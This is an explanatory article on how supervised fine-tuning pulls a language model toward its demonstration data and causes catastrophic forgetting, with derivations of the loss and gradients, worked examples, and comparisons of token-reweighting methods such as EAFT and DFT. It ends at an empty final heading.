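# How supervised fine-tuning pulls a language model toward a fixed dataset, and why it can cause forgetting

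## What are supervised fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on a much smaller set of prompts with ready-made answers, until it tends to produce answers of that kind. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network learns something new and drastically loses abilities it already had. The two often occur together. For example, SFT may make a model better at answering chemistry questions but worse at writing code or following instructions.

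### Language models as policies

A language model computes probabilities for the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance that the text continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

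The same multiplication, repeated for each token, gives the probability that the model produces a whole answer y to a prompt x, usually written π(y|x). Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines a policy as a function that assigns to every prompt a distribution over responses. A policy therefore assigns a probability to each of many possible answers to the same question, long or short, right or wrong.

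Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that improves its answers to one kind of question can also change its answers to all the others.

### Where the demonstrations come in

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text well, but that is different from answering a question. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint an example in which an early GPT model was given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road." *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, traces such behaviour to the pretraining text, where a quiz question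 is usually followed by more quiz questions.

SFT addresses this with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with ready-made answers. The procedure is almost the same as in pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each token of the demonstrated answer, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens. The loss has no term for anything else the model can do. SFT is supervised because every prompt comes with an answer that the developers treat as correct. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a robot or game-playing program learns by copying an expert.

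The answers can come from people, a stronger model, or the model being trained. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers, according to lecture slides by Princeton NLP (2026). In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 write answers for models of between one and eight billion parameters. In a second version of the experiment, which they call Self-SFT, each starting model answered the prompts itself and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Developers also mix these sources. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes adding successful answers from the developers' own preliminary reinforcement learning runs. The target distribution is the distribution of answers from which the demonstrations come, whatever their source.

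In most current pipelines, SFT comes early and reinforcement learning follows. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, makes SFT the first of eight stages after pretraining and uses 9.01 million samples for it, several hundred times as many as InstructGPT used. But developers also apply SFT to a finished assistant to add one skill, and many experiments on forgetting study this case. The starting model, π0, is the model just before the fine-tuning in question, whether it was a base model or a finished assistant.

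### Reinforcement learning and on-policy data

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it generates itself instead of ready-made ones. The model samples answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them (in the simplest case, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and the optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The updated model then samples new answers, and the cycle repeats. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. If two out of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are correct, GRPO makes those two more probable and the other six less probable.

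RL and SFT thus differ in where the training answers come from. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model, and off-policy data are answers from any other source. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes SFT as off-policy because the model trains on the opening words of someone else's answer, which may be words it would rarely have produced. Self-SFT is a borderline case because its data are on-policy at the first update, but the dataset stays fixed as the model changes.

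### KL divergence

To discuss how far fine-tuning has moved a model, researchers need a distance between policies. The usual choice is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes i,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ).

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, because the sum weights each outcome by its probability under P, the first distribution.

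Suppose that a starting model π0 answers some prompt in prose half of the time and with a bulleted list the other half. After fine-tuning, the new model π answers in prose 99% of the time and with a list 1% of the time. Then

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(π‖π0) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first figure is larger because it weights lists by their probability in the starting model, and lists have nearly disappeared. If they disappeared completely, the first figure would be infinite and the second only 0.69. So KL(π0‖π) grows sharply when a model stops doing something it used to do, while KL(π‖π0) mostly measures new behavior.

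In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) predict forgetting from the model's drift, which is KL(π0‖π) measured on prompts from the new task. Writing out the formula is more reliable than using the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL", because authors apply them to different pairs of distributions.

### The early history of catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew about catastrophic forgetting long before they fine-tuned chatbots. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made the problem famous in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. Within five trials on the second set, accuracy on the first fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth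 trial the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn conflicting lists of words also forget the older list, but gradually.

French attributes forgetting to the network storing everything in a single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one case to another, but it also means that any new training can disturb old knowledge. The review also includes more hopeful results. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost its old associations could often relearn them very quickly, so a score of zero did not prove that nothing was left, though later work found cases of deeper loss. McRae and Hetherington found that in highly structured domains, interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample of the domain. Language is highly structured, and pretraining covers a large sample of it, so one might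 have expected language models to be fairly safe from interference.

Research in the 2010s concentrated on limiting changes to the weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argued that a large network can solve a task with many settings of its weights, so some solution to a new task B probably lies close to the solution to task A. Ordinary training does not favour that nearby solution. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for task A. On a series of image-classification tasks, it preserved old skills while the network learned new ones. Penalising changes to all weights equally worked much less well. It reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning task B properly.

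Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, then fine-tuned generative language models of one to seven billion parameters on five writing tasks in succession, beginning with text simplification and ending with headlines. Pretraining had evidently not eliminated forgetting, since LLaMA-7B's score on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about the same as guessing among four options. Alpaca, a version of the same model that had already been instruction-tuned on general tasks, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%.

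These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were weak by present standards, and Luo and colleagues used only one order of tasks and one learning rate (which controls how much each update changes the weights). They cautioned that their choice of settings might have affected the results.

### How researchers measure forgetting today

Current studies report two numbers. The gain is the model's accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning minus its accuracy before. The drop is the average fall in accuracy over a collection of other tasks:

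gain = A(π, new task) − A(π0, new task)

drop = average over other tasks of [ A(π0, task) − A(π, task) ]

Here A is accuracy. A negative drop means that the model improved on the other tasks.

The other tasks are standard benchmarks. MMLU, on which LLaMA-7B did so badly, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, HumanEval tests whether the short programs it writes work, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Shenfeld and colleagues combined these four with one test of factual accuracy and one of resolving ambiguous references. Joshi and colleagues built a suite of tests in nine categories, including mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. The safety tests matter because fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour even when the training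 data are unrelated to safety.

An average over such a suite can hide a large loss in one category. If a model lost 45 points in one of nine equally weighted categories and nothing in the others, its average would drop by only 5. No suite covers everything a model could do before fine-tuning, so the drop is an estimate from a sample of abilities.

A comparison of two training methods also has to hold the gain fixed. A model that has learned nothing has forgotten nothing, so a low drop on its own is no achievement. The results of Chen and colleagues for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained to follow instructions, show the difficulty:

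| Method | Gain on IFEval (points) | Average drop elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| RL with GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |

RL forgot much less here, but it also learned less, so we can't tell from these figures how much SFT would have forgotten if it had stopped at a gain of 18.4. To address this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings. For each method, they kept only the models for which no other setting gave higher new-task accuracy without more forgetting. They then compared how much the two methods forgot at the same new-task accuracy. SFT still forgot more in their experiments, most clearly when the new task was mathematics.

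Researchers disagree about why it forgot more. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both blame off-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that answers from outside can pull a model to a policy far from its starting point, while a model that learns from its own samples tends to settle on a nearby solution. Joshi and colleagues reject the off-policy explanation because they found that ordinary SFT with gentler settings, especially a lower learning rate, can learn about as much and forget little. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found more forgetting at higher learning rates among models that fitted the demonstrations equally well. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes another cause: even demonstrations with entirely correct content carry a style, and fitting that style can disrupt the model's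 knowledge of which answers are right. Its proof covers only a simple linear model with one-token answers. These explanations can all be true. A distant target and large steps might each cause forgetting, and an experiment that changes only one of them cannot show how much the other contributes.

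## What does the cross-entropy loss pull a model towards?

The cross-entropy loss pulls a model towards the target distribution. The starting model is not in the formula, so keeping an old ability doesn't lower the loss. Fine-tuned models still keep many of their old abilities because training begins at the old weights and stops after a limited number of steps. The two main explanations of forgetting are that the training data are far from what the starting model would produce, which concerns where the loss pulls the model, and that the training steps are large, which concerns the path the model takes.

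### Why the minimum is the target distribution

Let q(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x under the target distribution. Averaged over all the answers that the demonstrators might have written, the loss for this prompt is

L(π) = −Σ q(y|x) · ln π(y|x)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Adding and subtracting Σ q · ln q splits it into two parts:

L(π) = Σ q · ln( q / π ) − Σ q · ln q = KL(q‖π) + H(q)

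H(q) is the entropy of the target distribution, which measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are. It doesn't depend on π, so training can lower the loss only by reducing KL(q‖π), which is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise. The policy with the lowest possible loss is therefore the target distribution. Chen and colleagues give the identity in this form.

For example, suppose a question's answer has three correct wordings, and demonstrators use each a third of the time. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gives the wordings probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has an average loss of 1.58 nats, of which 0.48 is the KL divergence. Training can remove the 0.48, but the other 1.10 remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict which wording the next demonstrator will choose.

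Because q comes first in KL(q‖π), the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a demonstrated answer approaches zero. An answer that no demonstrator would give has no term of its own. It affects the loss only by using up probability that could have gone to the demonstrated answers, and this is equally true of correct and incorrect answers. (RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimises a divergence in the opposite order, KL(π‖target).)

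Developers can't sum over every possible answer, so they use the answers in the dataset as a sample. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes SFT as a low-compute form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Full distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. SFT uses only the token the teacher produced, so its gradient is correct on average but noisy for any one sample.

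### The loss on individual tokens

Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, its negative logarithm is a sum:

−ln π(y|x) = −Σ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is all the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses this factorisation for expert solutions to physics problems, and the tokens in y_<t are always the expert's. If the demonstration is "The answer is 25", the loss adds up the negative log-probability of "The" given the prompt, of "answer" given the prompt and "The", and so on.

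Suppose the model would most likely have begun with "Adding" instead. The loss at the first position makes "Adding" less likely, but the demonstration doesn't show how to continue after it. When the model later answers a question by itself, it has to continue from its own words.

The sum also gives every token the same weight. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Distill Where You Fail* that SFT behaves like an RL algorithm that assigns a credit of 1 to every token the teacher wrote. The number 25 gets the same credit as the filler word "The", although some newer methods weight tokens differently.

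### The gradient on the logits

At each position, the network outputs a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

If d is the demonstrated token, the loss at this position is −ln π(d), which equals −z_d + ln Σ exp(z_u). Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

- π(d) − 1 for the demonstrated token
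- π(v) for every other token v

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. A step of size η raises the demonstrated token's logit by η · (1 − π(d)) and lowers every other token's logit by η times its own current probability. These changes sum to zero.

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe this as a flow from all the other tokens to the demonstrated one, and note two problems with it. First, the flow ignores meaning. If the training sentence is "I like coffee", the update lowers the logit of "tea" more than those of words that make no sense there, because the model gives "tea" a higher probability. Second, the flow continues after the demonstrated token has become the model's first choice, because the gradient shrinks as π(d) approaches 1 but reaches zero only at 1.

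The same calculation works when the target spreads its probability over several tokens. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) write the gradient for a general target Q as π(v) − Q(v). It is zero when the model matches Q, as in the previous derivation. Ordinary SFT is the special case where Q puts all its probability on the demonstrated token. They object to this target because a demonstrated token is rarely the only valid continuation.

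### An example with three correct wordings

The earlier model gives wordings A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. All three are equally correct, and the demonstration uses C. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each wording as a single token and ignore all other answers.

The loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. The gradients on the three logits are +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1, and what happens if the demonstration uses A instead.

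| | Loss before the step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After one step towards C | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| After one step towards A | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The loss is eight times as high for C as for A, even though both demonstrations are correct and the model's answers were correct from the start. The difference in loss comes entirely from wording. Training on C also changes the policy more, with a drift KL(π0‖π) of about 0.11 after one step, compared with about 0.03 for A.

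When C is the demonstration, B's logit falls, but its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.29 because A's logit falls further. A was 2.8 times as likely as B before the step and only 1.8 times as likely afterwards. The update reduced this ratio even though the demonstration contained no information about A and B.

Real models often face such choices. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined the next-token probabilities of several models on general instructions, code and mathematics. They found many positions where a model split its probability almost evenly among two, three, four, five or about ten tokens. The smaller groups were typically different reasonable ways to continue. The groups of ten were mostly digits in things like dates and ID numbers, which the model had no way to know. Wang and colleagues believe that much of the damage from SFT comes from suppressing these alternatives.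 The gradient shows that there is pressure to suppress them, but not how much of the forgetting that pressure causes.

There is some evidence that SFT narrows a model's answers in practice. *TMS* (2026) reports that SFT made a model's first attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, more accurate but sharply reduced the variety of its answers over repeated attempts. Part of that reduction is welcome, because a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers. But models trained with GRPO kept much more variety and still solved many problems when allowed a hundred attempts.

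### What the loss leaves out

None of these formulas contains π0. The loss depends on the demonstrations and the current policy, so two very different starting models that train on the same data have the same loss function with the same minimum. In the example, a model that began with probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 would also end at C if it trained for long enough, but it would have less far to go. Shenfeld and colleagues argue from this that outside answers can pull a model far from its starting point.

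It is easy to write a loss that does include the starting model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty of λ · KL(π0‖π) on the demonstrated contexts and show that this changes the target to a mixture:

new target = λ/(1+λ) · π0 + 1/(1+λ) · (the demonstrated token)

With λ = 1, the target in the three-wordings example becomes 0.35 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.525 for C. This makes C the most likely wording and keeps the old ratio of A to B. In plain SFT, λ = 0, so the starting model has no effect on the target, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

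Prompts outside the dataset don't affect the loss either. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions could lose its ability to write code, or improve at it, and the loss would be the same.

The pull depends on the gap between the target q and the current policy, so it is zero when the two match. If the demonstrations were unfiltered samples from the starting model, q would equal π0 and the average gradient would be zero at the start of training. In the example, A, B and C would make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the demonstrations, and their pushes would cancel out on average. Single examples would still move the model a little in random directions.

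### What training keeps anyway

The result of SFT still depends on the starting model π0, even though the objective does not include it, because training begins from π0. Many settings of the weights fit the demonstrations, and the training procedure determines which one the model reaches. Rofin and colleagues call this implicit regularisation.

We can see how this works in a model with two weights, w1 and w2, that chooses between a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. The right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is w1 + w2 on the new prompt, w1 − w2 on one old prompt, and −w2 on another. We train the model only on the new prompt. The table gives the probability of the right answer on each prompt.

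| Weights (w1, w2) | New prompt | First old prompt | Second old prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Reached by gradient descent (2.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Another solution (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but gradient descent never reaches the last one. The gradient on the new prompt is the same for both weights, so every update raises them by equal amounts. The difference w1 − w2 therefore stays at 2, and the first old skill is unchanged even though the loss has no term that preserves it. The second old skill depends on w2 alone, so it degrades. Forgetting in this model happens when training on the new prompt changes a quantity that an old prompt depends on.

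Step size makes little difference in such a simple model because every step points in the same direction. In a deep network, the direction changes as the weights change, so large and small steps can lead to different weights. Rofin and colleagues explain the extra forgetting at higher learning rates this way.

The number of training steps also matters. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, points out that a model with finite weights can never fully match a target that gives some tokens zero probability, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The model can only get closer by making its weights larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied this growth in linear classifiers trained on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. Gradient descent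 keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right, and the weights very slowly align with a direction that depends only on the data.

In the two-weight model, that direction is an equal increase in both weights. However long training lasts, the model does not get worse on the first old prompt, but it gets steadily worse on the second, so stopping early preserves more of its performance there. Early stopping does not always prevent forgetting, though. In one of their SFT runs, Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training, and they concluded that fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it.

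### One answer per prompt, and repeated epochs

The target distribution may contain many good answers to a prompt, but most SFT datasets contain only one. The optimiser computes the loss against the dataset, so if C is the only answer listed for a prompt, the model is trained towards a distribution that gives C a probability of 1 and everything else 0. That distribution has zero entropy, so the lowest possible loss is also zero. The dataset doesn't preserve the 1.10 nats of variety among the demonstrators.

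Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. Thrampoulidis gives the example of the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which may occur many times in a large corpus, followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". The target is then the frequency of each continuation. In SFT, a context consists of a prompt and the opening of an answer, and beyond the first few tokens it rarely occurs twice.

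A model can still learn variety from such data by generalising across prompts. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) describes two training examples, one with "begin" and one with "start", where both words are equally valid. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "begin" has a tiny loss on the first example and a huge loss on the second, so it gets a lower total loss by splitting its probability between the two words. The same applies to similar prompts, as long as the model has not memorised which word goes with which prompt.

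Repeated epochs, or passes through the dataset, make memorisation possible. During the first epoch every demonstration is new, and the updates follow, on average, the gradient of KL(q‖π) for the full target distribution. From the second epoch on, the model sees the same prompts with the same answers, and the updates increasingly push it to memorise each answer. In the three-wordings example, ten steps towards C bring the probabilities to 0.04, 0.04 and 0.92. After a hundred steps, the probability of C is about 0.99.

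In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repeating training data. They trained the base model Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions and kept the number of updates at 51,200, so more epochs meant fewer distinct solutions. They tested it on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

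| Epochs | Distinct demonstrations | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

The models did collapse towards single points. With more epochs, the training loss approached zero, the loss on unseen demonstrations rose, and the models became more certain of their predictions. By the usual standards this is severe overfitting, yet accuracy on the test problems more than doubled. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which the model did for 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Repetition eventually hurt a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

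Kopiczko and colleagues also tested for forgetting with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They compared training for many epochs on 200 demonstrations with training for one epoch on larger datasets, using the same number of updates. Both lowered the score, but repetition lowered it less. This is evidence against the simple idea that a model forgets more the closer it gets to a single-point target, but the evidence is limited because MMLU scoring only compares the probabilities of the listed options. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the losses in their experiments were on tasks where the model wrote out its answer, while multiple-choice scores held fairly steady. A model could therefore have lost more than MMLU measured.

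## Which words in the training examples push the model hardest?

Words the model would almost never have written push it hardest. Each training step raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, which is 95 times the push of 0.01 that a token with probability 0.99 gets.

Surprising words are a minority. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured token probabilities in MedCalc, a set of worked medical calculations based on patient notes. The median token had a probability close to 1 for all six models. The unlikely tokens tended to come early in an answer or in specialised content, such as the number in a clinical conversion factor. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025)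 found that roughly 20% to 24% of the tokens in its coding and mathematics data had a probability below 0.4. Several research groups suspect that this minority also causes most of the forgetting.

### Uncertainty and conflict

A token can be unlikely because the model spreads its probability over many tokens, or because it puts nearly all its probability on another token. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, H = −Σ π(v) · ln π(v), is high in the first case and low in the second. The table compares two positions where the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.05.

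| | Unsure: 20 tokens at 0.05 each | Conflict: one other token at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Upward push on the demonstrated token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Largest downward push on another token | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Drift KL(π0‖π) after one step of size 1 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The loss and the upward push are the same in both columns, but the downward push is spread lightly over 19 tokens in one case and falls entirely on the model's preferred token in the other. The second case, where the training example conflicts with the model's preference, therefore changes the policy about five times as much.

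Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a strong correction is desirable when the model is unsure, because the demonstration may contain something new. But when the model confidently prefers a coherent alternative, the demonstration may be noise, and the same correction can overwrite useful knowledge.

### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call tokens with low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". They found them by comparing the probability and entropy of every token in an SFT dataset with those of tokens in answers the model had sampled itself. The model's own tokens had either high probability or high entropy, but the SFT data also had a cluster where both were low. Many tokens in that cluster were names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms or noise. The high-entropy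 tokens included verbs and connectors at points where an argument could continue in several ways.

Sampling itself explains part of the gap between the plots. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.95, it will sample that token 95% of the time, so its own answers will rarely contain conflicts. The plots show that outside answers do contain conflicts, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether those conflicts cause forgetting.

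In a pilot, Diao and colleagues removed from the loss every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, and most of the forgetting disappeared. They concluded that such conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. However, removing tokens also leaves the model less to learn from. In a later test, they dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and the model's average mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 68.3 for the starting model.

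Their method, EAFT, therefore reduces the weight of these tokens instead of deleting them:

L = −Σ w_t · ln π(y_t | x, y_<t), with w_t = H_t / ln 20

H_t is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at position t. Dividing H_t by its maximum, ln 20, keeps the weight between 0 and 1. In the example above, the weight is 1 when the model is unsure and 0.07 in the conflict.

In their main experiment, Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 correct math solutions written by a much larger model. They measured forgetting as the average drop in scores on MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese pronoun resolution test.

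| Starting model | SFT gain | SFT drop | EAFT gain | EAFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM4-9B | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.7 | 1.1 |

Models trained with EAFT forgot less every time and learned almost as much. The differences in gain are too small to interpret. The mathematics score averages three tests, two of which have only 30 problems each, so one problem on either moves the average by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter result is the most informative, since the 4-billion-parameter model learned very little under either method.

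Results in other domains were mixed. On medical questions, EAFT matched SFT's accuracy and reduced the drop from 4.8 points to 1.6. On calling software tools, it reduced the drop from 6.3 points to 3.6 but gained only 0.3 points on the task, compared with 0.9 for SFT.

### Weights that depend on probability

Other methods look only at the demonstrated token's probability. *PriFT* (2026) calls most of these confidence-based, in contrast to entropy-based methods such as EAFT.

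Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, comes from rewriting SFT as a form of RL. Let y* be the demonstrated answer. SFT moves the weights in the direction ∇ ln π(y*|x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

∇ ln π(y*|x) = Σ π(y|x) · ( 1[y = y*] / π(y|x) ) · ∇ ln π(y|x)

where the sum runs over all answers y, and 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for any other. The right-hand side is the average update of an RL algorithm that samples answers from the model and pays a reward of 1/π for an exact match with the demonstration. An answer with a probability of 0.05 would come up once in 20 samples and earn a reward of 20.

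Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame this inverse weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. DFT cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which the optimiser treats as a constant:

L = −Σ p_t · ln π(y_t | x, y_<t), with p_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The DFT loss has the same gradient as −Σ π(y_t | x, y_<t), so DFT maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. The push on the token's logit becomes p · (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This push is largest at p = 0.5 and is close to zero for very unlikely tokens.

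The rewriting is exact, but describing the rewards as exploding can mislead, because SFT never samples and the push on a logit cannot exceed 1, however small p is. The factor 1/π only cancels the low probability that the model would have produced the answer. The RL view does help clarify that SFT gives rare answers much more influence than ordinary RL with a reward of 1 would.

Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), by Lin and colleagues, starts from a different question: how should one distribute weight over tokens so that the total loss is low but the weight doesn't collapse onto a few easy tokens? They minimise

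Σ w_i · ℓ_i + τ · Σ w_i · ln w_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on token i. The first term favours easy tokens and the second spreads the weight out. The solution is proportional to p^(1/τ), and in practice they use max(p^(1/τ), 0.01), so that no token disappears entirely. They set τ for each batch to the median of its answers' average losses. A difficult batch thus has a higher τ and more even weights.

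Wu, Tam and colleagues use the simplest rule, which they call Selective Token Masking. Training ignores every token to which the starting model gives a probability p below 0.4, which is equivalent to a perplexity (1/p) above 2.5.

For a demonstrated token at 0.05, the methods compare as follows. TALR's τ varies, so the table uses 0.5 as an example.

| Method | Weight | Value | Push on the logit |
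|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| DFT | p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TALR, τ = 0.5 | max(p^(1/τ), 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Selective Token Masking | 1 if p ≥ 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAFT, model unsure | H / ln 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| EAFT, conflict | H / ln 20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With τ = 2, TALR's weight would be 0.22. The three probability-based methods reduce the token's weight whether the model is unsure or confidently prefers another token; only EAFT distinguishes between the two cases. None of the weights is negative, so these methods can shrink a push towards a demonstrated token but never reverse it, as Li, He and colleagues point out.

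Diao and colleagues also tested DFT and TALR on their mathematics data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DFT gained 11.5 points and TALR 15.7, compared with 22.7 for SFT, and both forgot more than SFT did. This is evidence for using entropy, but their appendix describes TALR as concentrating on hard tokens, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' rule, so it is unclear whether they tested the published method.

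### What the model fails to learn

An unlikely token may be what the model is supposed to learn from the dataset. Lin and colleagues noticed that their models predicted most MedCalc tokens confidently but still did badly on the test. They suspect a few hard tokens, which they call "sparse but crucial", account for the failures. When they fixed τ at 1, which gives DFT's weight apart from the floor of 0.01, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7% on MedCalc. With the adaptive τ, it reached 58.3%.

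DFT shows the same weakness on facts. On competition mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 15.9% to 31.6%, while SFT raised it only to 18.0%. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already considers probable, which doesn't help if the model lacks the fact.

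In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that, across eight models and 27 benchmarks, reducing the weight of unlikely tokens worked better than ordinary cross-entropy where the model was already strong, and worse where it was weak. In between, no single loss was consistently best. In response, *InfoSFT* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens of moderate probability, on the grounds that the loss should neither fit every token equally nor neglect the unlikely ones.

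EAFT avoids part of this problem because it keeps the full weight on unlikely tokens when the model is unsure. It handles confident mistakes poorly, however, because entropy measures how sure the model is, not whether it is right. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that low-entropy tokens are often factual content such as nouns and numbers, so protecting them preserves errors as well as correct facts. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) identifies confident errors as a cause of incomplete learning even in ordinary SFT, because they tend to resist correction, and EAFT would weaken the correction further. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT can protect confident hallucinations and advise against using it to update outdated facts.

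### Do the methods beat well-tuned SFT?

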